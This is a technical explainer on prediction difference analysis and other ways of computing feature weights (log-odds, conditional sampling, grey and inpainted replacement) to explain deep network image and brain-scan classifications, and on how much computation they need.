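# Probabilistic feature weights for explaining deep network classifications, and what they cost to compute

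## What does it mean to give an input feature a weight for a class?

A feature weight is a signed number that measures how much one piece of an input counted for or against one class in a single prediction. Researchers compute feature weights to explain the outputs of deep neural networks, which have too many layers of arithmetic for anyone to follow a prediction by hand. One group of methods defines the weight as the change in the class probability when the feature's value becomes unknown. Estimating that change takes many runs of the network, so these methods are slow, and much of the research on them is about making them faster. Researchers also call a feature weight a relevance or an attribution. It differs from the network's own "weights", which are parameters fixed by training that stay the same for every input.

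Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, ran a photograph of a cockatoo through GoogLeNet, a network that sorts images into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network's top label was "cockatoo". The researchers coloured the parts of the photograph that counted for this label red and the parts that counted against it blue. The bird's face was the strongest red, but parts of its body were blue, even though the body is also cockatoo. Their explanation is that the body most likely counted towards "white wolf", the second-highest class. The map for "cockatoo" can show that the body lowered the cockatoo probability, but a map for "white wolf" is needed to check whether the body raised the probability of that class.

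A coloured overlay of this kind is a heat map: an image of the same size as the input, in which the colour at each point stands for the weight there. The feature is whatever unit of input receives a weight. In a photograph it can be a pixel or a square patch of pixels, in a table a column, in a text a word. The person who wants the explanation chooses the unit, and the number of features can be very large. The brain scans that Zintgraf and colleagues also studied have 902,629 volume elements each. (Research on the insides of networks uses "feature" for a learned pattern of internal activity, which is another matter.)

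### Scores and class probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes an input and picks a class from a fixed list, usually by computing a number for every class and taking the highest. In a deep network the input goes through a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. One run from input to output is a forward pass. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, and these scores can be any real numbers, so a final step called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

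$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the score of class $c$, the sum runs over all classes, and $p_c$ is the class probability. If a network has only three classes and a photograph scores 4 for cockatoo, 2 for white wolf and 1 for tabby cat, the exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their total of 64.7 gives class probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

If the wolf score falls from 2 to 1 and the other two scores stay the same, the cockatoo probability rises from 0.844 to 0.909. A feature can therefore count against a class either by lowering that class's score or by raising a rival's. If Zintgraf and colleagues guessed correctly, the body of their cockatoo counts against the cockatoo class in the second way.

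They also compared the two kinds of map on AlexNet, an older image network. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the raw scores looked much the same for all three, because similar characteristics identify every kind. The maps for the class probabilities differed, and the ears were the crucial difference. The score maps are therefore more useful for explaining why the network classified the animal as an elephant, and the probability maps for explaining why it chose one kind of elephant over another.

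The outputs of a softmax are positive and sum to one, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right nine times in ten when it gives its top class a probability of 0.9. A feature weight explains the network's output, whether or not that output is an accurate estimate of the class's probability.

### Odds and log-odds

If making a feature unknown lowers the class probability, subtracting the new probability from the old one is the wrong way to measure the evidence the feature gave for the class. The statistician I. J. Good gives a short argument for this in *Weight of Evidence*. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4, from 3/4 to 1, and from 0.9 to 1.15 are all rises of 1/4, but the first is moderate support for a hypothesis, the second makes it certain, and the third is impossible.

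Good's remedy uses odds. A class with probability $p$ has odds of $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 gives odds of 9, or nine to one. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2 they are measured in bits, so odds of 9 give log-odds of 3.17 bits.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | −3.17 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 5.61 |
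| 0.99 | 99 | 6.63 |

Raising a class's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 is worth about 0.06 bits. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 is also a step of one percentage point, but it is worth 1.01 bits, more than seventeen times as much, because it halves the probability of all the other classes combined, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, while the first step only reduces it from 50 per cent to 49.

Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation of the log-odds scale, illustrates the same point with five independent pieces of evidence, each favouring a hypothesis by two to one. Starting from even odds, the probability rises from 50 per cent to roughly 67, 80, 89, 94 and 97. Each piece of evidence adds exactly one bit to the log-odds, but the steps in probability shrink from 17 points to 3.

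Good calls the step the weight of evidence, which is added to the initial log-odds to give the final log-odds. Alan Turing worked with such quantities in wartime codebreaking, where the unit was the deciban, about a third of a bit. Good thinks a deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive. By that standard, people would notice the step from 0.98 to 0.99, which is about three decibans, but not the step from 0.50 to 0.51, which is about a sixth of a deciban.

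Log-odds also fit the softmax well. With just two classes, the natural logarithm of the odds equals the difference between the two scores. With more classes it equals the score of the class in question minus a smooth version of the maximum over its rivals:

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j}$$

Taking log-odds thus undoes the squeezing of large scores into the narrow space just below 1.

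The log-odds scale has a drawback when a network is confident. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.999 changes the log-odds by 3.3 bits, as much as a fall from 0.91 to 0.50, but a user would notice only the second, which puts the label in doubt. A large weight in bits therefore need not mean that the feature mattered to the label, and a careful reader will want to see the two probabilities as well. The log-odds are also infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a program that uses them has to keep its probabilities away from both values.

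### Averaging over an unknown value

A network needs a number in every input position, so we can't leave a feature blank and must define "the prediction when this feature is unknown". The probabilistic approach averages the prediction over the values the feature could have had, weighting each value by its probability. This is called marginalising the feature.

An invented example with two features shows the arithmetic. Suppose we sort 100 bird photographs by whether the bird has a crest and whether its plumage is white.

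| | White | Coloured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crest | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No crest | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The totals on the right give the marginal distribution of the crest: 40 per cent of the birds have one and 60 per cent do not, whatever their colour. The column under "White" gives a conditional distribution. Of the 40 white birds, 30 have a crest, so the probability of a crest given white plumage is 75 per cent. Given coloured plumage, it is 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent. The marginal and conditional distributions differ because crest and colour are not independent in these photographs.

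Suppose further that a classifier gives a white bird with a crest a cockatoo probability of 0.95, and a white bird without one 0.30. The photograph to explain shows a white bird with a crest. We can measure how much the crest counted by treating it as unknown, keeping the plumage white, and taking a weighted average of the two predictions. The conditional distribution gives 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.30 ≈ 0.79. The marginal distribution gives 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.56.

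The original prediction has log-odds of 4.25 bits. This falls to 1.89 bits with the conditional distribution and to 0.35 bits with the marginal one, so the crest's weight is 2.36 bits or 3.90 bits, respectively. The conditional weight is smaller because white plumage already makes a crest likely, and only the conditional average takes this into account.

If a feature has two possible values, the average takes two forward passes, one of which the user has already run. A patch of a photograph has too many possible contents to list, so a program has to sample replacement patches and run the network on each. Zintgraf and colleagues used ten samples per patch.

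### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation can cover one prediction or a model's behaviour over all its inputs. A common way to explain the overall behaviour is to shuffle the values in one column of a table and measure how much accuracy the model loses. Repeating this for each column ranks the columns by their importance to the model as a whole. The ranking cannot explain why a bank's model turned down a particular applicant, because a column that hardly matters on average may have been decisive in that case.

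Zintgraf and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to distinguish brain scans of HIV patients from those of healthy people. The model has one coefficient for each volume element of the scan, and neuroscientists often plot these coefficients to show which elements matter. The resulting map is the same for every patient. The researchers also computed feature weights by removing small blocks of the scan, which gave each patient a separate, less scattered map. The classifier was right only 69.3 per cent of the time, and the researchers claim no medical validity for the maps, so the experiment illustrates the two kinds of output but shows little about the disease.

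Feature weights explain single predictions. Each weight applies to one input, one class and one network, and changing the network can reverse its sign. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier account of the same approach, includes a photograph of a penguin whose head counted for the class in one image network, VGG, and against it in AlexNet. In a photograph of a tabby cat, large parts of the face counted against "tabby cat" in GoogLeNet, while an ear counted strongly in favour. These few pictures, from networks now more than ten years old, can't support a general claim about any of the three networks, but they do show that a heat map describes how one network's output depends on one picture, not what makes an animal a penguin.

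### Three families of methods

Probabilistic removal methods treat features as unknown, average the prediction over the values those features could have had, and derive the weights from the resulting change in the prediction. Gradient-based methods compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the score changes when the feature changes slightly. Activation-based methods take the grids of numbers that a network's inner layers produce for an image and combine them in a weighted sum to make a heat map.

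To compute derivatives, a program runs a forward pass, then works back from the output to the input, applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer. This backward pass gives the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel and takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Because it requires access to the inside of the network, Robnik-Šikonja (2018) puts gradients in a separate category of explanation methods, those that exploit the workings of a particular kind of model. Removal requires only the ability to submit inputs and read the resulting probabilities.

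The three families measure different things, and the difference is clearest in the sign of the weight. A negative derivative at a pixel means that making the pixel slightly brighter would lower the score. If the pixel is part of a dark eye, this may be because the darkness of the eye supports the class. A negative weight from removal means that the pixel, with the value it has, counted against the class. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* notes that the sign of a derivative carries a different kind of information, and its gradient maps, included for comparison, use absolute values. Two heat maps in the same colours can therefore show different quantities for the same picture. A reader has to know what a weight means in a given method before judging whether it is correct.

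Methods also differ in how many runs of the network they need. A basic gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. Removing features one at a time takes tens of thousands of forward passes for a single image, according to *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018), which reported times of more than an hour for some large models of that period. Removing features in combinations can require far more passes. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) applied a rule for dividing credit among the players of a cooperative game to the feature values behind a prediction. The time for an exact calculation grew exponentially with the number of features, so they had to use sampling instead.

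## How does prediction difference analysis compute the weights?

Prediction difference analysis (PDA) makes one feature unknown at a time and uses the change in the class probability as that feature's weight. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko introduced it in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008). A user has to choose how to obtain a prediction without the feature and how to compare it with the original.

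### Making the feature unknown

Let $x$ be the whole input, $x_i$ the feature to weigh, and $x_{\setminus i}$ all the other features. The classifier returns $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of class $c$ given $x$. PDA compares this with $p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$, the probability of $c$ given everything except $x_i$. Most classifiers can't compute this second probability directly.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways round this. A user can mark the value as missing, but Zintgraf and colleagues point out that few classifiers allow it. A user can also retrain the classifier without the feature. For a deep network this would take a training run per feature, and the new network might use the remaining features differently, so the comparison would no longer isolate what the feature did in the original prediction. The method that suits deep networks is to marginalise the feature:

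$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{v} p(x_i = v \mid x_{\setminus i}) \; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i = v)$$

This is the conditional average from the crest example, with $v$ standing for each value that the feature could have.

The conditional probability of a value is hard to model when there are many features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore used the overall frequency of each value in the data, thereby assuming that the feature is independent of the others. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes the procedure for ordinary tables. For a column of categories, the program makes one prediction per category. For a column of numbers, it divides the range into intervals, makes a prediction at the midpoint of each, and weights the predictions by the probabilities of the intervals.

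A table with four columns of zeros and ones illustrates prediction difference analysis. The class is 1 if an odd number of the first three columns contain a 1, and 0 otherwise. The fourth column is irrelevant. A perfect model gives the row 1, 0, 1, 1 a probability of 1 for class 0. That probability drops to 0.5 if any one of the first three values is unknown, but stays at 1 if the fourth is unknown. The differences are therefore 0.5 for each relevant column and 0 for the irrelevant one, which is correct. However, the same procedure can mislead when several features are each enough to determine the class.

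### Comparing the two predictions

Suppose a classifier gives class $c$ a probability of 0.9 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0.5 when $x_1 = 0$, with the other features held fixed, and that the actual value is 1. If both values are equally likely, the average prediction is 0.7. If the other features make $x_1 = 1$ 90 per cent likely, the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered three measures of the change from the original 0.9:

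| Measure | Formula | Both values equally likely | $x_1 = 1$ has probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of probabilities | $p(c \mid x) - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$ | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Difference of information | $\log_2 p(c \mid x) - \log_2 p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$ | 0.36 bits | 0.07 bits |
| Difference of log-odds | $\log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$ | 1.95 bits | 0.55 bits |

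The last measure is the weight of evidence, which Zintgraf and colleagues adopted for images. In the example, the original log-odds are 3.17 bits, and the averages of 0.7 and 0.86 have log-odds of 1.22 and 2.62 bits.

The difference of information depends only on the probability of $c$, whereas the difference of log-odds also depends on the probability of the alternatives. When the average is 0.7, learning that $x_1 = 1$ multiplies the probability of $c$ by 9/7, which contributes 0.36 bits. It also divides the probability of the alternatives by three, from 0.3 to 0.1, which contributes 1.58 bits. The weight of evidence is the sum of the two, so most of its 1.95 bits comes from the alternatives becoming less likely.

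Blücher and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, prefer the difference of information. They argue that if two features don't interact, the weight of the pair should equal the sum of the separate weights. They take two features not to interact if, given the remaining features, the two are independent both within the class and in the data as a whole. Differences of information then add up, but differences of log-odds may not. Differences of log-odds do add up if the features are instead independent within the class and outside it, as the naive Bayes classifier assumes. The argument therefore favours the difference of information only for someone who accepts their definition of "no interaction".

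Whichever measure the user picks, the program should average the probabilities before taking logarithms. Blücher and Strodthoff insist on this order because the rule for marginalising applies to probabilities, not their logarithms. In the example, averaging the log-odds of 3.17 bits and 0 gives 1.58 bits, and so a weight of 1.58 instead of 1.95.

In Robnik-Šikonja's example with the four columns, the original prediction has a probability of 1 and therefore infinite log-odds. The usual remedy is the Laplace correction, which pulls every probability slightly towards an equal share for each class:

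$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. With two classes and 100 training examples, a probability of 1 becomes 101/102, and each of the three relevant columns gets a weight of 6.66 bits. With 10,000 training examples the weight is 13.29 bits, although the model and its predictions are the same. For a network trained on 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, about the size of the ImageNet competition's training set, the correction caps the log-odds at 10.3 bits. When a prediction is close to certain, the largest weights depend partly on this correction, so comparing them between networks trained on different data is risky.

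### The weight as a likelihood ratio

The difference of log-odds has a second interpretation, which follows from Bayes' rule. Write $\bar{c}$ for "some class other than $c$". Multiplying the probability of the feature's value by the classifier's output gives the joint probability of value and class, given the other features. Dividing by the probability of the class then gives the probability of the value within the class:

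$$p(x_i \mid c, x_{\setminus i}) = \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i}) \; p(c \mid x)}{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

The same equation holds with $\bar{c}$ in place of $c$. When we divide one by the other, the probability of the feature's value cancels, and what remains on the right is the odds with the feature known over the odds with it unknown. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2 \frac{p(x_i \mid c, x_{\setminus i})}{p(x_i \mid \bar{c}, x_{\setminus i})} = \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x) - \log_2 \text{odds}(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

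The right-hand side is the PDA weight. The left-hand side compares how common the feature's value is inside and outside the class, among inputs whose other features all have the same values. In the example with equally likely values, $x_1 = 1$ has a probability of 0.45/0.7 = 0.643 within the class and 0.05/0.3 = 0.167 outside it. The ratio is 3.86, and its logarithm is again 1.95 bits.

This interpretation requires the classifier and the replacement distribution to be consistent with a single joint distribution of features and classes. If the program draws replacement values from overall frequencies, ignoring the other features, the ratio describes an imaginary population in which the feature is independent of the rest. For the ratio to describe real data, the classifier's probabilities must also be accurate.

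For this reason Blücher and Strodthoff calibrate the classifier before they explain it, using temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant chosen to make the probabilities more accurate. Suppose the classifier in the example has two classes and calibration halves its scores. The probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75, the probability of 0.5 stays the same, and the weight computed with equally likely values falls from 1.95 bits to 0.85, even though no input's predicted label changes. Calibration makes sense for a user who wants to know how much evidence the feature actually provides for the class, but not for one who wants to know what moved the output of the network as it stands.

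### Why predictable features lose weight

The likelihood ratio explains why the weight in the worked example drops from 1.95 bits to 0.55 when the other features make the actual value 90 per cent likely. The probability of a value given the other features is an average of its probabilities inside and outside the class, weighted by how likely each case is. If the other features make the value certain, the average is 1, so both probabilities must be 1, their ratio is 1 and the weight is 0.

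Unexpected values get weights of greater magnitude in the same way. If $x_1 = 1$ is 90 per cent likely but the actual value is 0, the prediction is 0.5 instead of the expected 0.86, and the weight is −2.62 bits. If both values were equally likely, the weight would be only −1.22 bits.

A feature can get a weight of zero for two reasons. The network may ignore it, so that changing it has no effect on the output, or the other features may fully determine its value. Suppose the network uses only one pixel, and a neighbouring pixel always has the same value. The conditional distribution then allows only the original value, so the prediction never changes and the pixel gets a weight of zero even though the network depends on it. This may be acceptable to someone who wants to know what information each pixel adds to the others, but it misleads anyone who wants to know which pixels the network uses.

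A feature value that is likely but not certain given the other features can still have a large weight in log-odds. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9999 when $x_1 = 1$ and 0 when $x_1 = 0$, and the other features make $x_1 = 1$ 90 per cent likely. The average prediction is about 0.90, and the weight of $x_1 = 1$ is 10.1 bits without the Laplace correction. Measured as a difference of information, the weight is only 0.15 bits, which is the most that any value with a probability of 0.9 can contribute in favour of a class. So the choice of measure also determines how strongly PDA discounts predictable features.

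### Estimating the likelihoods directly

PDA needs only the classifier and a source of replacement values to obtain the likelihood ratio, so it never has to estimate a likelihood. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, do estimate the likelihoods, by fitting a model of how the features are distributed within each class. They use the classifier's predictions as the class labels so that the result explains the classifier and not the true labels. Fitting is the most computationally demanding step but happens only once, whereas PDA has to rerun the classifier for every feature of every new input.

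Their example is a patient with a fever. If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without flu, the fever doubles the odds of flu, so its weight of evidence is one bit. This weight is the same whether flu is rare or common, because it doesn't depend on the prior odds.

PDA weighs each feature given all the others. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead put the features in an order and weigh each one given those before it, so that the weights add up exactly to the total change in log-odds. If two features are exact copies, the first in the order gets all of their joint weight and the second gets none, whereas PDA with a conditional distribution gives both zero. This breakdown of the total is only as meaningful as the order, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest choosing from known dependencies between features, at random, or by sorting the weights.

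They also rule classes out in stages, because the evidence for one class against all the rest is hard to interpret when there are many classes. Their method might first show why the classifier favours viral over bacterial diseases, and then why it favours flu over the other viral diseases.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how well the weights can be estimated from a limited number of examples. The error fell as they used more examples and grew with the number of features. The classifier and the fitted model both assumed that features are independent within each class, so the experiment didn't measure the error that arises when that assumption is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the approach is of limited use for images, where the distribution within a class is hard to estimate.

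They then watched ten machine-learning practitioners use the tool. The participants had one to twenty years of experience but on average rated their familiarity with the weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they answered questions about a model that uses 59 features to sort news articles into six categories, such as "Lifestyle" and "Business".

Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior class probabilities, which took up a third of the tutorial on average. Most participants eventually ignored the priors or used them wrongly. They could still use the weights to answer questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool also displayed class probabilities. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative feature value. With the help of the staged explanations, seven accurately answered the questions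 about why the model had ruled out particular classes. The results show that practitioners can learn to use weights in log-odds, but not that this scale is easier than another, because nobody in the study used a rival method or a display in plain probabilities.

### From table columns to image patches

Zintgraf and colleagues made two changes to PDA for photographs. They removed patches instead of single pixels, because they expected a network to be robust to losing a single pixel. They also replaced the overall frequencies with a conditional distribution, because a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, the earlier version of their work, gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky, which is very unlikely even if red pixels are common in photographs as a whole.

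Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels and a larger patch of $l$ by $l$ pixels around it.
2. Draw new contents for the inner patch from a probability model, given the pixels in the border between the two patches.
3. Put the new contents into a copy of the photograph, run the network and record the class probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $S$ probabilities, and average them.
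5. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction, and add the result to a running total for every pixel in the inner patch.
6. Move on to the next patch, one pixel along. After the last patch, divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

For most experiments they set $k$ to 10, $l$ to 14 and $S$ to 10. The probability model is a multivariate normal distribution, or Gaussian, which describes the numbers in the large patch by their means and by how each pair varies together. If $w$ stands for the inner patch and $b$ for its border, the new contents come from a Gaussian with

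$$\text{mean} = \mu_w + \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(x_b - \mu_b), \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma_{ww} - \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{bw}$$

Here $\mu$ contains the means and $\Sigma$ the covariances. The mean of the new contents is the average patch, shifted according to how the actual border differs from the average border. In a colour photograph, with three numbers per pixel, the model uses the 288 numbers in the border to predict the 300 numbers in the patch.

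*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* fits the means and covariances on about 25,000 patches from ImageNet. It uses one model for all positions, assuming that a pixel's relation to its neighbours is the same everywhere in a picture. The border is only two pixels wide on each side, so "predictable" here means predictable from that thin frame. The Gaussian can continue a plain sky, but it can't predict one eye of an animal from the other. Zintgraf and colleagues expected better image models to lower the weight of predictable pixels further, but to require more computation.

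A pixel's final weight is the mean of the weights of all the patches that contain it. With $k$ = 10, a pixel away from the edge of the photograph lies in 100 patches. A pixel of plain background next to an eye can turn red because many of the patches that contain it also contain part of the eye. Each likelihood ratio applies to a whole patch, and the coloured map shows a smoothed version of these ratios.

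This averaging may also explain why ten samples were enough. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more samples, but each pixel's weight was already based on 1,000 altered photographs. Blücher and Strodthoff tried 5, 50 and 200 samples on an artificial regression task without overlapping patches, and found that the weights needed high statistical accuracy to resolve the effect of an interaction between two features.

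### What the image experiments found

Zintgraf and colleagues compared conditional sampling with marginal sampling, in which replacement patches came from the same position in other photographs. They show the results for pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, both of which GoogLeNet classified correctly. Conditional sampling concentrated the weights more around the object, while marginal sampling gave large weights to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, most visibly in the saxophone picture. They report the same tendency throughout their experiments and used conditional sampling for the rest of them.

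This comparison relies on judgement by eye. A map that follows the object's outline looks better to a person, but the network may have relied on the background, in which case a good map should highlight it. The comparison shows that conditional sampling gives less weight to predictable pixels, as the formula requires, but it doesn't show which map describes the network more accurately.

When they tested different patch sizes on AlexNet, they expected that removing one pixel would have no effect on the prediction, but the effect was measurable, and some pixels were especially sensitive. With such small patches, they found the signs of the weights hard to interpret. Larger patches gave smoother maps that were easier to interpret, but the maps became blurred when the patches were too large. They judged ten by ten pixels a good compromise.

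The earlier version of the paper compares the top 5 per cent of pixels from PDA and from the gradient map when the patch is a single pixel. PDA mostly picked out the outline of the object, while the gradient map mostly picked out the object itself. The conditional distribution probably contributes to this, because an edge pixel is harder to predict from its neighbours than one in the middle of a uniform surface.

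The maps for large patches are not averages of the maps for small ones. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) helps explain why, using functional ANOVA to split a function into the separate contributions of its features and the contributions of their interactions. In these terms, PDA with a conditional distribution measures the "full" effect of a feature or patch, which includes every interaction it takes part in. If two pixels matter only in combination, the weight of each one includes the whole interaction, while the weight of a patch containing both includes it once. Adding or averaging the single-pixel weights therefore can't reproduce the weight of the patch.

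### Hidden units and raw scores

The same procedure can explain a number inside the network. Let $h$ be the values in one layer and $z$ the value of a unit in a later layer. Zintgraf and colleagues make the value $h_i$ unknown, average $z$ over its possible replacements, and subtract:

$$\text{AD}_i(z \mid h) = z(h) - \sum_{h_i} p(h_i \mid h_{\setminus i}) \; z(h_{\setminus i}, h_i)$$

They call this the activation difference. It doesn't use odds, because a unit's value isn't a probability. The difference is on the same scale as $z$, so a difference of 2 need not mean an equally strong effect for two different hidden units.

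In their experiments, the researchers removed patches of a photograph to explain the activations of units in three layers of GoogLeNet. Each layer contains many feature maps, which are grids of units that apply the same filter at different positions. The researchers computed a heat map for every unit in a feature map and averaged the results. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the first layer responded to simple patterns such as edges, and a middle layer responded to parts of the cat's face. Few feature maps were active in the last convolutional layer, which they took as a sign of specialisation. Across several photographs, one feature map from the middle layer responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background. These descriptions of what the units do are guesses based on a handful of pictures.

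Raw class scores also have no odds, because they are not probabilities, so the activation difference is used for them too. Zintgraf and colleagues used it to compare raw-score maps with probability maps, and the maps for three kinds of elephant differed only after the softmax. Their maps for a picture of a hot-air balloon suggest how a rival class can shape a probability map. For the VGG network, the basket under the balloon mattered far more than any other part, and the second-highest class was "parachute". They presume that the network had learned to tell balloons from parachutes by the square basket. A map for the raw balloon score would help to test this, because a feature that only lowers the parachute score should have no weight there. For the same picture, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky around the balloon.

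### The brain scans

The medical experiment used scans of 100 HIV patients and 70 healthy people from a hospital in Amsterdam. The scans recorded fractional anisotropy, which is sensitive to fine tissue damage and is lower on average in patients. Zintgraf and colleagues trained the logistic regression on twelve slices of each scan, using only 70 of the patients so that the two groups were the same size. The classifier was right 69.3 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

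They removed 3 × 3 × 3 blocks of voxels, conditioning each on the 7 × 7 × 7 block around it. Anatomy makes position matter more in a brain scan than in a photograph. The maps became slightly easier to interpret when they also conditioned on which cell of a coarse grid the block lay in. The maps of four patients and four healthy people showed distinct patterns for the two groups, with differences between individuals.

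The simplicity of logistic regression makes it possible to work out what these maps contain. Its log-odds are a constant plus a weighted sum of the inputs, with a coefficient $\beta_j$ for each volume element $x_j$. Removing a block $B$ therefore changes the natural log-odds by approximately

$$\sum_{j \in B} \beta_j \left( x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \text{border}] \right)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[x_j \mid \text{border}]$ is the value to be expected from the surrounding tissue. (The equation would be exact if the program averaged log-odds rather than probabilities.) Only the term in brackets depends on the patient. An element stands out on the map if the classifier gives it a large coefficient and its value in this patient departs from what the neighbouring tissue suggests. The averaging over overlapping blocks then smooths the map, which probably accounts for much of the difference from the scattered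 map of raw coefficients.

If damage lowers the values evenly across a region, the values bordering each block will also be low. The expected values then fall along with the actual ones, so the weights shrink even where the classifier relies on the damage. A doctor who reads the map as a picture of the disease could therefore miss a large, uniform lesion. Even a much more accurate classifier would not remove this risk, because it comes from the conditional distribution.

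## What should replace a feature that is removed?

The simplest way to remove part of a photograph is to paint over it in grey. This needs no probability model and only one forward pass, but the network responds to the grey area as it does to any other input. A photograph with grey squares is usually out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the network's training data, and the output can be erratic. The change in the class probability then measures the effect of the grey as well as the loss of the feature.

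Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a photograph of a freight car that a network classifies correctly with probability 0.832. Greying out irregular pieces of the background lowers the probability to 0.003, although the car is still there. When a generative model fills the same pieces with plausible scenery instead, the probability is 0.898. The fall to 0.003 therefore came from the grey fill, not the loss of the background.

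The grey pieces came from LIME, a method that hides random sets of image segments, fits a linear model to the network's outputs, and uses the model's coefficients as feature weights. Agarwal and Nguyen made 100,000 images with hidden segments from 200 photographs. The network labelled about 20.5 per cent of them "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom). If all 1,000 labels were equally common, these three would account for 0.3 per cent.

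Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and ran the photographs through ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The label soon changed even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most labels had nothing to do with the original. Many were "maze", "carton" or "crossword puzzle", the last of which a photograph with scattered black squares does look a little like. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests that removing pixels at random may disturb a network more than removing them in an orderly way, because the random pattern adds more information of its own.

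### Fixed values and blur

Painting a region in one colour assumes that the colour is neutral, but the choice is arbitrary. Jain and colleagues computed LIME weights for ResNet-50 with eight different colours and compared the highest-weighted patches. Maps made with two different colours agreed barely more than random maps would. Sometimes the colour is evidence for a class. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) found that black patches shifted the predictions of a network that classifies hair colour in portraits towards black hair.

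A fixed colour or a blur can also remove too little. Agarwal and Nguyen took 1,000 photographs of birds, cut out the bird and filled the hole in four ways. The network Inception-v3 classified 92.3 per cent of the originals correctly. It still classified 26.4 per cent correctly when the bird was blurred and 13.3 per cent when it was grey, compared with 8.9 per cent when a generative model filled the hole with background. A grey silhouette keeps the bird's outline, and a blur keeps its colours as well. Random noise gave the lowest figure, 4.4 per cent, but it also leaves the outline visible, so the noise itself may have caused part of the drop.

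Even when a whole photograph was blurred, the network gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32 in a sample of 2,000. Computing a weight with this blur therefore often means comparing the photograph with a blurred version that the network can still recognise.

### Values from other inputs and from a local model

Marginal replacement copies the patch from other photographs. Each copy takes almost no computation to make, but the program needs several to get an average, and each requires a forward pass. The replacement content is always real, but because the method treats the patch as independent of its surroundings, it can create combinations that never occur, such as a square of sea in the middle of a face.

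The Gaussian patch model of Zintgraf and colleagues, a form of conditional replacement, also takes little compute, because a program can calculate its matrices once and reuse them for every patch. Its samples stand out less than grey squares, but they may still be out-of-distribution, since the model can't continue a branch or a face across the removed patch.

### Inpainters

An inpainter is a network trained to fill holes in photographs. Using one assumes it has learned what natural images look like and that its training images resemble the photograph to be explained. Agarwal and Nguyen put an inpainter called DeepFill-v1 into three explanation methods and changed nothing else. The first slides a grey square of 29 by 29 pixels across the photograph, and the second is LIME. The third, MP2, is their own simplified version of a method that searches for the smallest region that destroys the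 prediction when blurred. They tested the methods on 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and another 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

For ImageNet, they drew a box around the strongest part of each heat map and compared it with a box people had drawn around the object. They counted an error if the area shared by the two boxes was less than half of the area the boxes covered together.

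| Method | Error with grey or blur | Error with inpainter |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% |
| MP2 | 24.4% | 24.03% |

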